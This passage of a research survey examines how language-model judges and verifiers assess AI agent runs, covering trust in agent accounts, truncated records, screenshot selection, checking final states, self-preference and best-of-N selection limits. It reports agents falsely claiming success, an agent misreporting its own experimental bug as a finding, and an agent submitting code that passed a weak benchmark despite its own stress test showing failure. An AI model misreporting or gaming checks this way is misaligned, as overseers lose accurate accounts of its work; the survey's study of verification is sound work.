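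Many of the errors came from judges trusting the agent's account. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row, wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent said it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges also missed parts of the request. One accepted a run in which the agent only put a box of cereal in the cart, though the user had asked it to buy the cereal.

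Showing the judge more of the final page did not reliably help. Lù and colleagues varied the input of one judge, GPT-4o mini:

| Final page given as | Precision | Recall | Share of repetitive runs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

The screenshot gave the best precision and the page text the best recall, but using both was best on neither measure. The last column shows how often the judge detected that an agent was going in circles, for example by repeatedly clicking a disabled button. It did so most often when it wasn't shown the final page. Lù and colleagues think the extra information distracts the judge. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so stronger judges may handle it better.

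Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested several current models, including GPT-5.6, on runs from the same benchmark. Their precision was 77 to 89 percent, but they accepted only 35 to 65 percent of the successful runs. Part of the change is a higher threshold for acceptance. The best model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was about 0.93.

The benchmark's labels are open to dispute. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 runs labeled successful and considered eight failures under their own guidelines. If that proportion held for all the runs labeled successful, a judge that followed those guidelines perfectly would have a recall of 73 percent. Some of the new judges' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect a stricter standard than the experts applied.

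### What a shortened record leaves out

Long runs often have to be shortened to fit in a prompt. When the prompt is cut off, as it was for Xia and colleagues' small judge, the judge may never see some of the candidates. Agent systems also shorten records on purpose. They may drop old history, report several operations as one, or give part of the job to a second agent and record only its answer.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the damage from each of these. They took about 2,200 test cases from four agent benchmarks and had seven models judge each one twice, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden. They then counted how many of the judges' correct verdicts were lost:

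| Type of judge | Old history removed | Operations grouped into one | Second agent's work hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 14.1% | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Can ask for the missing details | 18.2% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| Must first decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 18.7% | 34.5% | 34.0% |

Nearly all the direct judges' losses were wrong verdicts, although these judges look the most reliable here. When operations were grouped, the judges that had to assess the evidence first gave wrong verdicts in 10.6 percent of cases and no verdict in 24.0 percent. Declining to answer is often the right response to missing evidence, and it can prompt the system to fetch the details. Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts across all the judges.

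In a follow-up with two of the models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23 to 33 percent of the lost verdicts, so missing evidence did not cause every loss. Adding the names and order of the hidden actions raised recovery to 34 to 54 percent, and restoring the complete text raised it to 74 to 83 percent. A list of the commands an agent ran is therefore a poor substitute for their arguments and output.

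The judges that could request missing details still lost more correct verdicts than the direct judges did. The comparison is rough because each type of judge started with a different set of correct verdicts, but it suggests that access to evidence doesn't help much if the judge doesn't request it when needed.

### Which screenshots to show

An agent that works through a browser or a desktop can produce a screenshot at every step. Showing all of them makes the important one hard to find, while showing only the last few can leave it out. Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier that selects screenshots separately for each requirement:

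1. A model writes a list of requirements from the task alone. When one prompt both wrote and scored the list, the model tended to tailor the requirements to what the agent had done.
2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each requirement and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the run once from the actions alone and once with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the images don't support. The screenshots take precedence over the agent's words.
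4. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart, and then decides whether the user would consider the task done.

For the sneaker, the judge might use a screenshot of the selected option to check the colour, and one of the checkout page to check the price limit.

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two earlier ones on 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled. WebVoyager's judge receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. WebJudge receives all the actions and at most five screenshots. The third column is a measure of agreement with people in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

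| Judge | Model | Agreement | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 improved WebVoyager's agreement by 0.23. Keeping GPT-5.2 and changing how it received and assessed the evidence added another 0.22, so the design of the judge mattered about as much as the model. Rosset and colleagues credit the screenshot selection for their judge's advantage, but they also say that better lists of requirements produced about half of the improvement during development, so the screenshots don't account for all of the 0.22 gain.

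People can also miss the decisive screenshot. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they had overlooked a problem it described. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but a specific screenshot is easier to check than a bare score.

### Describing what each action changed

A system can also turn each run into text instead of selecting images. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, a model receives each action and the screenshots taken before and after it, then writes down what changed. For a click, the system marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds a close-up of the same area from the second. This can reveal that a click on "Save" did nothing, even if the agent treated the file as saved. The judge then compares the descriptions of all the runs,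 along with each run's first and last screenshots.

The test used the 361 usable tasks in OSWorld, a set of tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. Choosing among ten runs raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6 to 69.9 percent and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8 to 60.2 percent. Choosing from a pool of five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs gave a success rate of 72.6 percent, about the same as the human result of 72.4 percent.

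With the ten GPT-5 Mini runs, the study also compared different ways of presenting them to the judge:

| Judge's input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (average run) | 49.8% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| A description of what each action changed | 60.2% |

Each of these inputs alone produced a gain of at least five points, and the descriptions of changes doubled that. The comparison with screenshots is somewhat unfair, because the prompt had room for only five images from each run, while the descriptions covered every step. But the captions also covered every step, so describing changes seems to work better than describing one screen at a time.

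Lù and colleagues had found the opposite with a different kind of summary. Llama 3.3 70B reached a precision of 52.5 percent when it judged runs from summaries of how the page text had changed, and 67.7 percent when it read the agent's steps and the final page. The two judges also used different prompts and scoring rules, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. The OSWorld system had stronger models, close-up images and several runs to compare, any of which could have made its summaries more useful.

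A separate experiment shows how much depends on the model that writes the descriptions and how much on the one that compares them. The runs came from Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on average without a judge. The table shows the share solved with each pairing:

| | Runs compared by Qwen3 | Runs compared by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by Qwen3 | 40.9% | 49.4% |
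| Descriptions by GPT-5 | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Using GPT-5 for the comparison added 7 to 9 points, while using it for the descriptions added 2 to 4. If the budget covers the stronger model for only one of the two jobs, it is better used as the judge. Describing and comparing runs costs about a fifth as much as producing them.

In 159 tasks, the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures. According to the benchmark's scripts, the judge chose a successful run in 78.4 percent of these tasks. The researchers then reviewed the judge's apparent errors, found that the scripts had rejected some valid solutions, and raised the figure to 92.8 percent. Because they reviewed only those cases, they would not have found failed runs that the scripts had wrongly accepted.

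Of the 12 errors that remained, eight came from inaccurate descriptions. In one, the user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo, but the agent set the vibrancy to −17 and the description left out the minus sign. The other four errors involved agents that could write code as well as click. When an agent hides the right spreadsheet rows with a short program, there is little to describe. The judge preferred a run in which the agent did not notice that its program had worked and kept clicking, which made the description longer and more convincing.

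### Looking at the result itself

The final state of a file or database doesn't depend on how well anyone describes it. The benchmark in *Anchor* (2026) has agents work in Odoo, a program for running a business, and then uses a script to check the final database against a list of rules. The script doesn't check how the agent reached that state, so the same checks work for agents that write code, use a browser or control a desktop.

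Such scripts are hard to fool with words, but somebody has to write them for each task, and they can be too rigid. In tests by Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8 percent, higher than any judge's, but they identified only 55.9 percent of the successful runs. One script was written to match the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. On WebArena, such errors put Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found that GPT-4o had succeeded more often, 42 percent of the time, against 33 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

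A judge that can use tools could inspect the result without a script for each task. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office programs. For the last two groups, they repeated the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, so the judge could open files or query the database. Access to tools and the environment raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 0.13, to 0.72.

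That is a substantial gain, but many errors remain, and the test avoided some difficult conditions. Shi and colleagues left out shopping and travel searches because prices and pages change too quickly. A judge that inspects the real sneaker page an hour after the purchase may find a different price from the one the agent paid. The researchers also left out office tasks whose final state they could not reproduce reliably.

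Other systems collect the evidence differently. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, which breaks the judgment into small questions and sends an agent into the live environment to answer them. Another system, SmartSnap, trains the working agent to take screenshots that prove it has finished, so that a small judge has less to read. Because the working agent chooses the evidence, it could leave out a screenshot that shows its mistake.

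### Agent-as-a-Verifier

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, from November 2026, goes furthest in replacing the agent's account with checks. Its judge consists of six prompted language-model roles and an ordinary program that controls them:

1. The first model lists the claims that the agent's work depends on, before any check has run.
2. The second works out what the task requires. It receives the task and basic information about the original files, but not the agent's actions, answer or finished files. An agent therefore can't lower the standard by announcing an easier goal, such as passing its own tests.
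3. The third looks for gaps in these requirements. It tries to imagine a bad result that would meet them all, or a good result that would break one.
4. The fourth proposes a way to check each requirement, the fifth carries it out, and the sixth reviews the evidence. They can run programs, inspect files or do calculations.
5. The controlling program combines the results into a verdict. None of the language models can pass a run by itself.

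The verdicts, from best to worst, are:

- **Verified:** every requirement holds, and the evidence is conclusive.
- **Supported:** every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited.
- **Partial:** some checks were impossible, and the rest succeeded.
- **Unverified:** a check crashed or failed review, or all the evidence came from the agent's record.
- **Refuted:** conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a requirement.

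In the sneaker task, the judge would need evidence from the product page or the order to confirm that the sole is soft, because the agent's remark that it is would not count as proof. Without that evidence, the judge would not give the run full marks, however convincing the transcript was.

For the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test described earlier, the researchers recovered each run's finished files by replaying its recorded commands in the official test environment. On the 36 tasks where the choice of run mattered, the system solved 30 and LLM-as-a-Verifier solved 24. Across all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. An oracle would have solved 86, so the checks closed half of the gap between LLM-as-a-Verifier and the oracle.

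The lead is uncertain because a task earned credit if any run tied for first place passed, and the study doesn't report how many rankings had ties. It also gives two rules for breaking ties, one based on the number of violations of optional requirements and the other on the share of requirements that the judge verified. Neither can separate two "verified" runs, because that verdict means every requirement holds. If a passing run and a failed run shared first place in 12 of the 30 credited tasks, choosing between them at random would lose six tasks on average, enough to eliminate the lead over score-based judging.

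The checks are also slow. Producing a run took about three minutes and cost two cents, while checking one took tens of minutes. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds. The two judges used the same model but very different amounts of computation, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better evidence rather than more computation.

### What the checks missed, and what they caught

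The system missed six of the 36 tasks. In two, it verified a failed run because its checks relied on something the agent had produced. For example, it tested the answers in a database repair against the agent's repaired database. In two others, it read the task too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the judge rejected the only successful run for also importing a standard Python module. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-recognition model unavailable in its test environment.

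A stronger model fixed some of these problems. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. GPT-5.6 Luna verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's own ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra confirmed only what the agent had reported and what the file contained, and gave a "partial" verdict. But Terra repeated the mistakes about the repaired database and the extra Python module. The researchers chose these cases because they knew Luna had made errors in them, so the cases don't show how often Terra would do better.

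The study also reports that the judge can catch solutions that cheat the benchmark, though it describes only one. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector. The agent added a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that can fail when the entries differ enormously in magnitude. The program passed because the benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size and its speed test did not check the answers. The judge tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program broke the condition stated in the task.

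The shortcut works on ordinary matrices, so it is hard to call this cheating. But the agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure, and the agent delivered the program anyway. A judge that rejects such a run is right about the task, but the benchmark counts the rejection as an error.

The same checks can guide an agent while it works. The agent submits claims during the run and receives a counterexample when one turns out to be false. On two of the three benchmarks, it also had to continue if it tried to stop without passing, up to three times for each final answer:

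| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash software) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

These results are much better than those Vasudev and colleagues got by warning agents that they would probably fail. A counterexample tells the agent what to fix. The judge here also needed no training. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about one part in 10¹⁵, too little for its numerical calculations to detect. The judge found the error using algebra, and the agent corrected it.

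The checks did not always help. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with them and 6 only without them. It attempted each task just once in each condition, so some of these differences are luck. The checks also made runs take about ten times as long, and the study didn't test whether several independent attempts in the same time would have done as well.

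## Can a model judge its own runs fairly?

Many training-free systems use the same model as both agent and judge, as Xia and colleagues did with LLaMA-3-8B, because this avoids running a second model. The obvious objection is that if the model could recognise a bad run, it might not have produced it.

A model judging its own runs also has the same gaps in knowledge as when it acted, so it tends to approve its own mistakes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) explain why in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*. Evaluating an answer partly means answering the question again and comparing the results, and two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do. Models may also favour text that resembles their own, even when it isn't better.

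One argument for letting a model judge its own runs is that it judges them with hindsight, after they finish, and can compare several side by side. If the agent bought the same shoe in four runs, but in a fifth opened the description, found that the shoe had a hard sole and moved on, the judge can use that discovery as evidence against the other four.

These advantages depend on the setup, because a judge of single steps has no hindsight. In *Counsel*, by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), judges checked each step of customer-service and coding agents using only what the agent knew at that point, while the human reviewers of their criticism could read the whole run. The reviewers agreed with the best judge on where the error was for about 88 percent of the steps it flagged, but accepted its explanation for only about 65 percent.

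Seeing the alternatives also has limits. If every run shares a mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and long runs are hard to compare. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking one good run from a set with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed run. Some drop is inevitable with more wrong options, but it was largest when the judges had to compare what happened over the course of long runs.

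### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Doubts about self-judging go back to research on self-correction. *Hard2Verify* (2025) cites studies, including work by Huang and colleagues from 2023, showing that language models struggled to correct their own mistakes on hard reasoning problems. Correction is more demanding than selection because the model has to find the error and produce something better, while a judge choosing among runs only has to rank them.

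Current coding agents can often fix a mistake once they know it exists. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Without feedback, the agents repaired 8 to 30 percent of newly failing tests during the next request. After a single message reporting only that verification had failed, they repaired 28 to 60 percent. Starting afresh without the message did not help. Much of the difficulty is therefore noticing the mistake, which is the judge's job.

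### Improving with self-assigned scores

A model's scores for its own work can still be good enough to learn from. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 attempt a task repeatedly while its weights stayed fixed:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, scores the attempt.
3. The attempt and its scores go into the prompt for the next attempt.
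4. The prompt alternates between asking for something new and asking for the best answer that the earlier scores suggest.

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 6, 9 and 13, which can still make 24 because 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. Adding 4 and 9 instead leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't. The model scored each step from 0 (impossible) to 3 (sure).

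| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| Reflexion (written reflections on earlier attempts) | 44% |
| Self-Refine (written self-criticism) | 47% |
| Best-of-N, chosen by a program that checks the answer | 49% |
| Self-assigned scores in the prompt | 90% |

The 90 percent figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of 50 attempts solved it, so an agent that has to submit one answer would still need to recognise the right attempt. But the scores clearly helped the model produce better attempts. Results were worse when Song and colleagues set every score to zero, or removed the scores and only asked for new answers. Klissarov and colleagues had seen no significant benefit from adding a learned reward to a model's prompt, so the growing record of scored attempts may explain the difference.

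The method also did well at creative writing, although the scorer there had a reference paragraph to compare with, and another language-model judge decided the final result. The only agent task was the simulated science laboratory, where the scores came from the environment. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent can improve over repeated runs by scoring itself.

### Own errors and other models' errors

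To compare self-judging with judging by others, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If a judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 54/74, or 73 percent, a gain of 13 points. If it accepts the same 54 but only 10 wrong answers, the gain is 24 points.

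Models produced the smallest gains when judging their own answers and the largest when judging answers from other model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the stronger reasoning models, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. These models often check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits the objection that a model has already removed the errors it can find, so judging its own answer afterward adds little.

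However, the comparison doesn't control for model strength. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and tend to make more obvious errors. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Shared errors could explain this, but strong models may also write similar solutions and make mistakes that are harder to spot.

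*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, in new conversations that hid which model had written each answer. A statistical model then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the judge had written it.

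Without such an adjustment, a model whose errors are hard to detect can seem to favor its own work. *Hard2Verify* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting its own faulty mathematical solutions than those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so some of them were probably just hard to spot.

### Reviewing agents' code

None of those tests involved agents. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models review code written by all ten, including its own. The set contained 109 pairs of implementations from each model, with one wrong and one correct implementation of the same request in each pair. The reviewers judged each of the 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written it.

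The models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Having another model from this group review the runs, instead of the model that produced them, would not have made the judgments reliable.

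The test was unusually hard because an agent had already decided to submit each wrong implementation, which filtered out the mistakes that agent could find. But the other nine models had not screened the code, and they missed the remaining mistakes too. The reviewers also judged one implementation at a time. A judge that compared the correct and wrong versions side by side might have done better.

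*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a model judges its own work also depends on how it is asked. GPT-5 wrote patches for software issues and rated their correctness. When it rated them in a new conversation, its AUROC for telling working patches from failing ones was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote the patch and the rating in one reply. Ratings of wrong patches rose the most. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even in the two formats that had lowered GPT-5's score.

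In this test, a model that judged its own run in a new conversation was as accurate as another model. Telling the model in the prompt that it had written the code made little difference in a related test of security ratings, and more reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. A new conversation takes somewhat more compute because the model has to process the run again.

The result was 0.99 here but close to guessing in the larger code review, probably because the errors were of different kinds. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 write each patch in one go, so some failures may have been obvious, whereas Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run and test their code before submitting it.

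### Do models favour their own work?

A model shows *self-preference* when it favours its own output more than human judges do. Panickssery and colleagues found this in leading models of the time, which could also distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. To test whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own text. The models' preference for that text changed along with their ability to recognise it.

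A strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility using questions with checkable answers. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary, it found that the preference causes errors mainly when the judge's own answer is wrong. Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which more advanced models were no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

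Other tests found little self-preference:

- Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four models corrections to drafts that broke an instruction. A program had confirmed both the fault and the fix. The models showed little or no special resistance to correcting their own drafts.
- In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents scored 117 papers that they had written. Codex gave every author its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave every author its highest, so general strictness mattered more than authorship.

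In best-of-N, a judge that adds a point to every run still picks the same winner. A simple preference for its own work therefore doesn't change the choice when all the candidates come from one policy. Self-preference matters more when the candidates come from different models, as when Kwok and colleagues used a Gemini judge to choose among runs by Claude, Gemini and MiniMax models. It also matters when a judge decides whether a run is good enough to stop, or compares an agent's work with a person's.

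A model that prefers its own work to a person's may be recognising its own text or applying poor standards. Current models do fall short of professional standards. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. A judge with the same misunderstanding would rate that report highly no matter who had written it. One way to distinguish a shared misunderstanding from a preference for one's own work would be to check whether other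 models also prefer the weaker work.

Removing a model's name from its output doesn't remove its style. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark that uses Gemini 3 Flash as both a contestant and the judge, goes further by withholding the record of the run. The judge receives the task, the final output, a log of what changed and one criterion at a time, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning, although the output may still have a recognisable style. An agent's explanations can also mislead a judge that reads them, a risk that Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) raise in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*.

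### Order and length

Judges can favour a run because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose run 1 deserves a score 0.2 points higher than run 2, but the judge adds 0.5 points to whichever run comes first:

| Order | Run 1's lead |
|---|---|
| Run 1 first | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Run 2 first | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Average | 0.2 |

Judging the pair in both orders and averaging the scores removes the bias toward the run shown first, as long as being first adds the same bonus each time. If the judge only names a winner, it will pick whichever run it sees first both times. Swapping the order then exposes the bias but leaves a tie. This is another reason to use expected scores instead of just the name of the winner.

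Judging two runs in both orders doubles the number of calls. For a list of five runs, five calls are enough to put every run in each position once. Shuffling the list requires no more calls, but it only makes the position bias random unless the judge rereads the list in new orders. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring one candidate at a time, but the judge then can't compare it with the alternatives.

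Length bias is harder to remove because a long run is equally long in either position. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes it as a preference for longer runs even when the extra steps add nothing. Shi and colleagues note that successful runs on computer tasks usually take fewer steps, so this bias can favour failures. Their benchmark includes long successes and short failures so that a judge can't do well just by preferring short runs.

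Averaging repeated readings doesn't help if every reading favours the longer run. Checking the final result against specific requirements reduces the influence of length, though a long final report could still get a higher score. Anyone who knows the outcomes of a set of runs can test for this bias by checking whether the judge's mistakes tend to favour the longer run.

### When does a second judge help?

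Adding judges helps only if they catch mistakes the first one misses. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two runs 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time.

If two judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, simple voting between them is no more accurate than using one. They are both right 49 percent of the time and disagree 42 percent of the time, so settling disagreements with a coin flip gives 49 + 21 = 70 percent. To benefit from the second judge, the system has to use the strength of each preference, or respond to disagreement with a third opinion or a test.

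A model from a different company may still make the same errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten agents failed on the first attempt at about 45 of the 280 chains. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number would have been less than one. The agents were writing code rather than judging it, but the result shows how often models from different developers can fail on the same tasks.

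A second reading by the same model can also find something new. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which another model and a fresh copy of the original model found partly different planted errors. It also cites a study of Claude and Codex reviewing each other's work, in which the effect depended on which model was the reviewer and some answers got worse after review.

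Choosing a second judge therefore requires testing candidates on the agent's own runs. The test should measure how many failed runs the second judge rejects that the first judge accepted, and how many good runs it also rejects. A second judge with a better overall score can still add little if it accepts the same failures.

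## How accurate must the judge be, and can more search make things worse?

Suppose an agent makes two runs at a task, and each succeeds with probability p. Both succeed with probability p², and then the choice between them doesn't matter. Exactly one succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and this is the only case in which a judge can help. If the judge picks the successful run from such a mixed pair with probability q, the agent's success rate is

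p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.5, the success rate is 0.25 + 0.5q. A judge that guesses gives 50 percent, the same as random selection, and a perfect judge gives 75 percent. However, the greedy run is often better than the average sampled run. If it succeeds 55 percent of the time, the judge must be right in more than 60 percent of mixed pairs for choosing between two sampled runs to beat it.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the judge's choice affects the outcome in fewer pairs. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of its tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. The average is still 50 percent, but only 18 percent of the pairs are mixed, instead of 50 percent. To beat the same greedy run, the judge has to be right in 78 percent of the mixed pairs.

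*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example of this unevenness. On 128 mathematics problems, an average of 27 percent of Llama-3-8B's attempts were correct. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Why success levels off

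When an agent makes more than two runs at a task, a common rule is that the judge accepts or rejects each run and the agent submits a random accepted one. Suppose 20 percent of the agent's runs are good, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the good runs and 20 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 runs, it accepts 18 good ones and 16 bad ones. The run the agent submits is therefore good only 53 percent of the time (18/34), however many runs it makes.

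Iyengar gives the exact formula for N runs. If a is the probability that a run is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted, then

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the probability that the judge accepts at least one run. Here a = 0.18 and s = 0.34:

| Runs | At least one good run | Success with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
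| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% |
| 20 | 99% | 53% |

When the agent has only one run, using the judge lowers the success rate, because the judge sometimes rejects a good run and leaves the agent with nothing to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in software repair, using a language-model scorer from the R2E-Gym project. With one run, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The best rule was to ignore the scorer when there was one run, use a lenient threshold when there were two, and use a stricter one when there were four or more.

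The main way to raise the plateau is to accept fewer bad runs. If the judge in the example accepted every good run, the plateau would rise only from 53 to 56 percent. If it instead accepted 10 percent of the bad runs rather than 20, the plateau would rise to 69 percent.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that wrongly accepted answers limit how much repeated sampling can help. In its experiments, a program was accepted if it passed a set of tests. When wrong submissions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. One reason is that an agent usually solves the tasks that are easy for it within a few attempts, and on tasks it can't solve, further attempts only give it more chances to submit a wrong program that passes the tests.

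Using more judges doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. On the MATH-500 problems, voting raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but also the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so the vote usually accepted them too. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and raised the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 percentage points.

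Voting lowers the ceiling on a task whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In the MATH-500 totals, the factor was 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones.

Many systems submit the highest-scoring run instead of a random accepted one. The limit then depends on how often the highest-scoring runs are good, and that rate can be higher or lower than the average among accepted runs. On MATH-500, a score that combined many weak verifiers selected correct answers for 86 to 93 percent of problems, compared with about 81 percent for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same score selected correct answers for only about 43 percent of problems, fewer than a single call to a random judge did.

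### Why overall agreement can mislead

Developers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with reference scores over a whole test set. Landesberg's study from March 2026, the source of the earlier figures on tied scores, shows why this is a poor test for best-of-N. It covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider good enough. But picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt gave a recovery of only 21 percent, where

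recovery = (judge's result − random result) ÷ (oracle's result − random result)

A small example shows how the two measures can come apart:

| Run | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy request, run 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy request, run 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard request, run 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard request, run 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over the four runs is 0.95, yet the judge gives the worse run the higher score on both requests. The correlation is high because the scores separate the easy request from the hard one, but this doesn't help the agent choose between two runs of the same request.

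The *within-prompt correlation* removes this effect by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers before comparing them. It is −1 in the example and was 0.27 in Landesberg's data. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores. Ties hid part of the remaining signal, since at least two answers shared the top score for 99 percent of the prompts.

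Landesberg also tested five judges on the same 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
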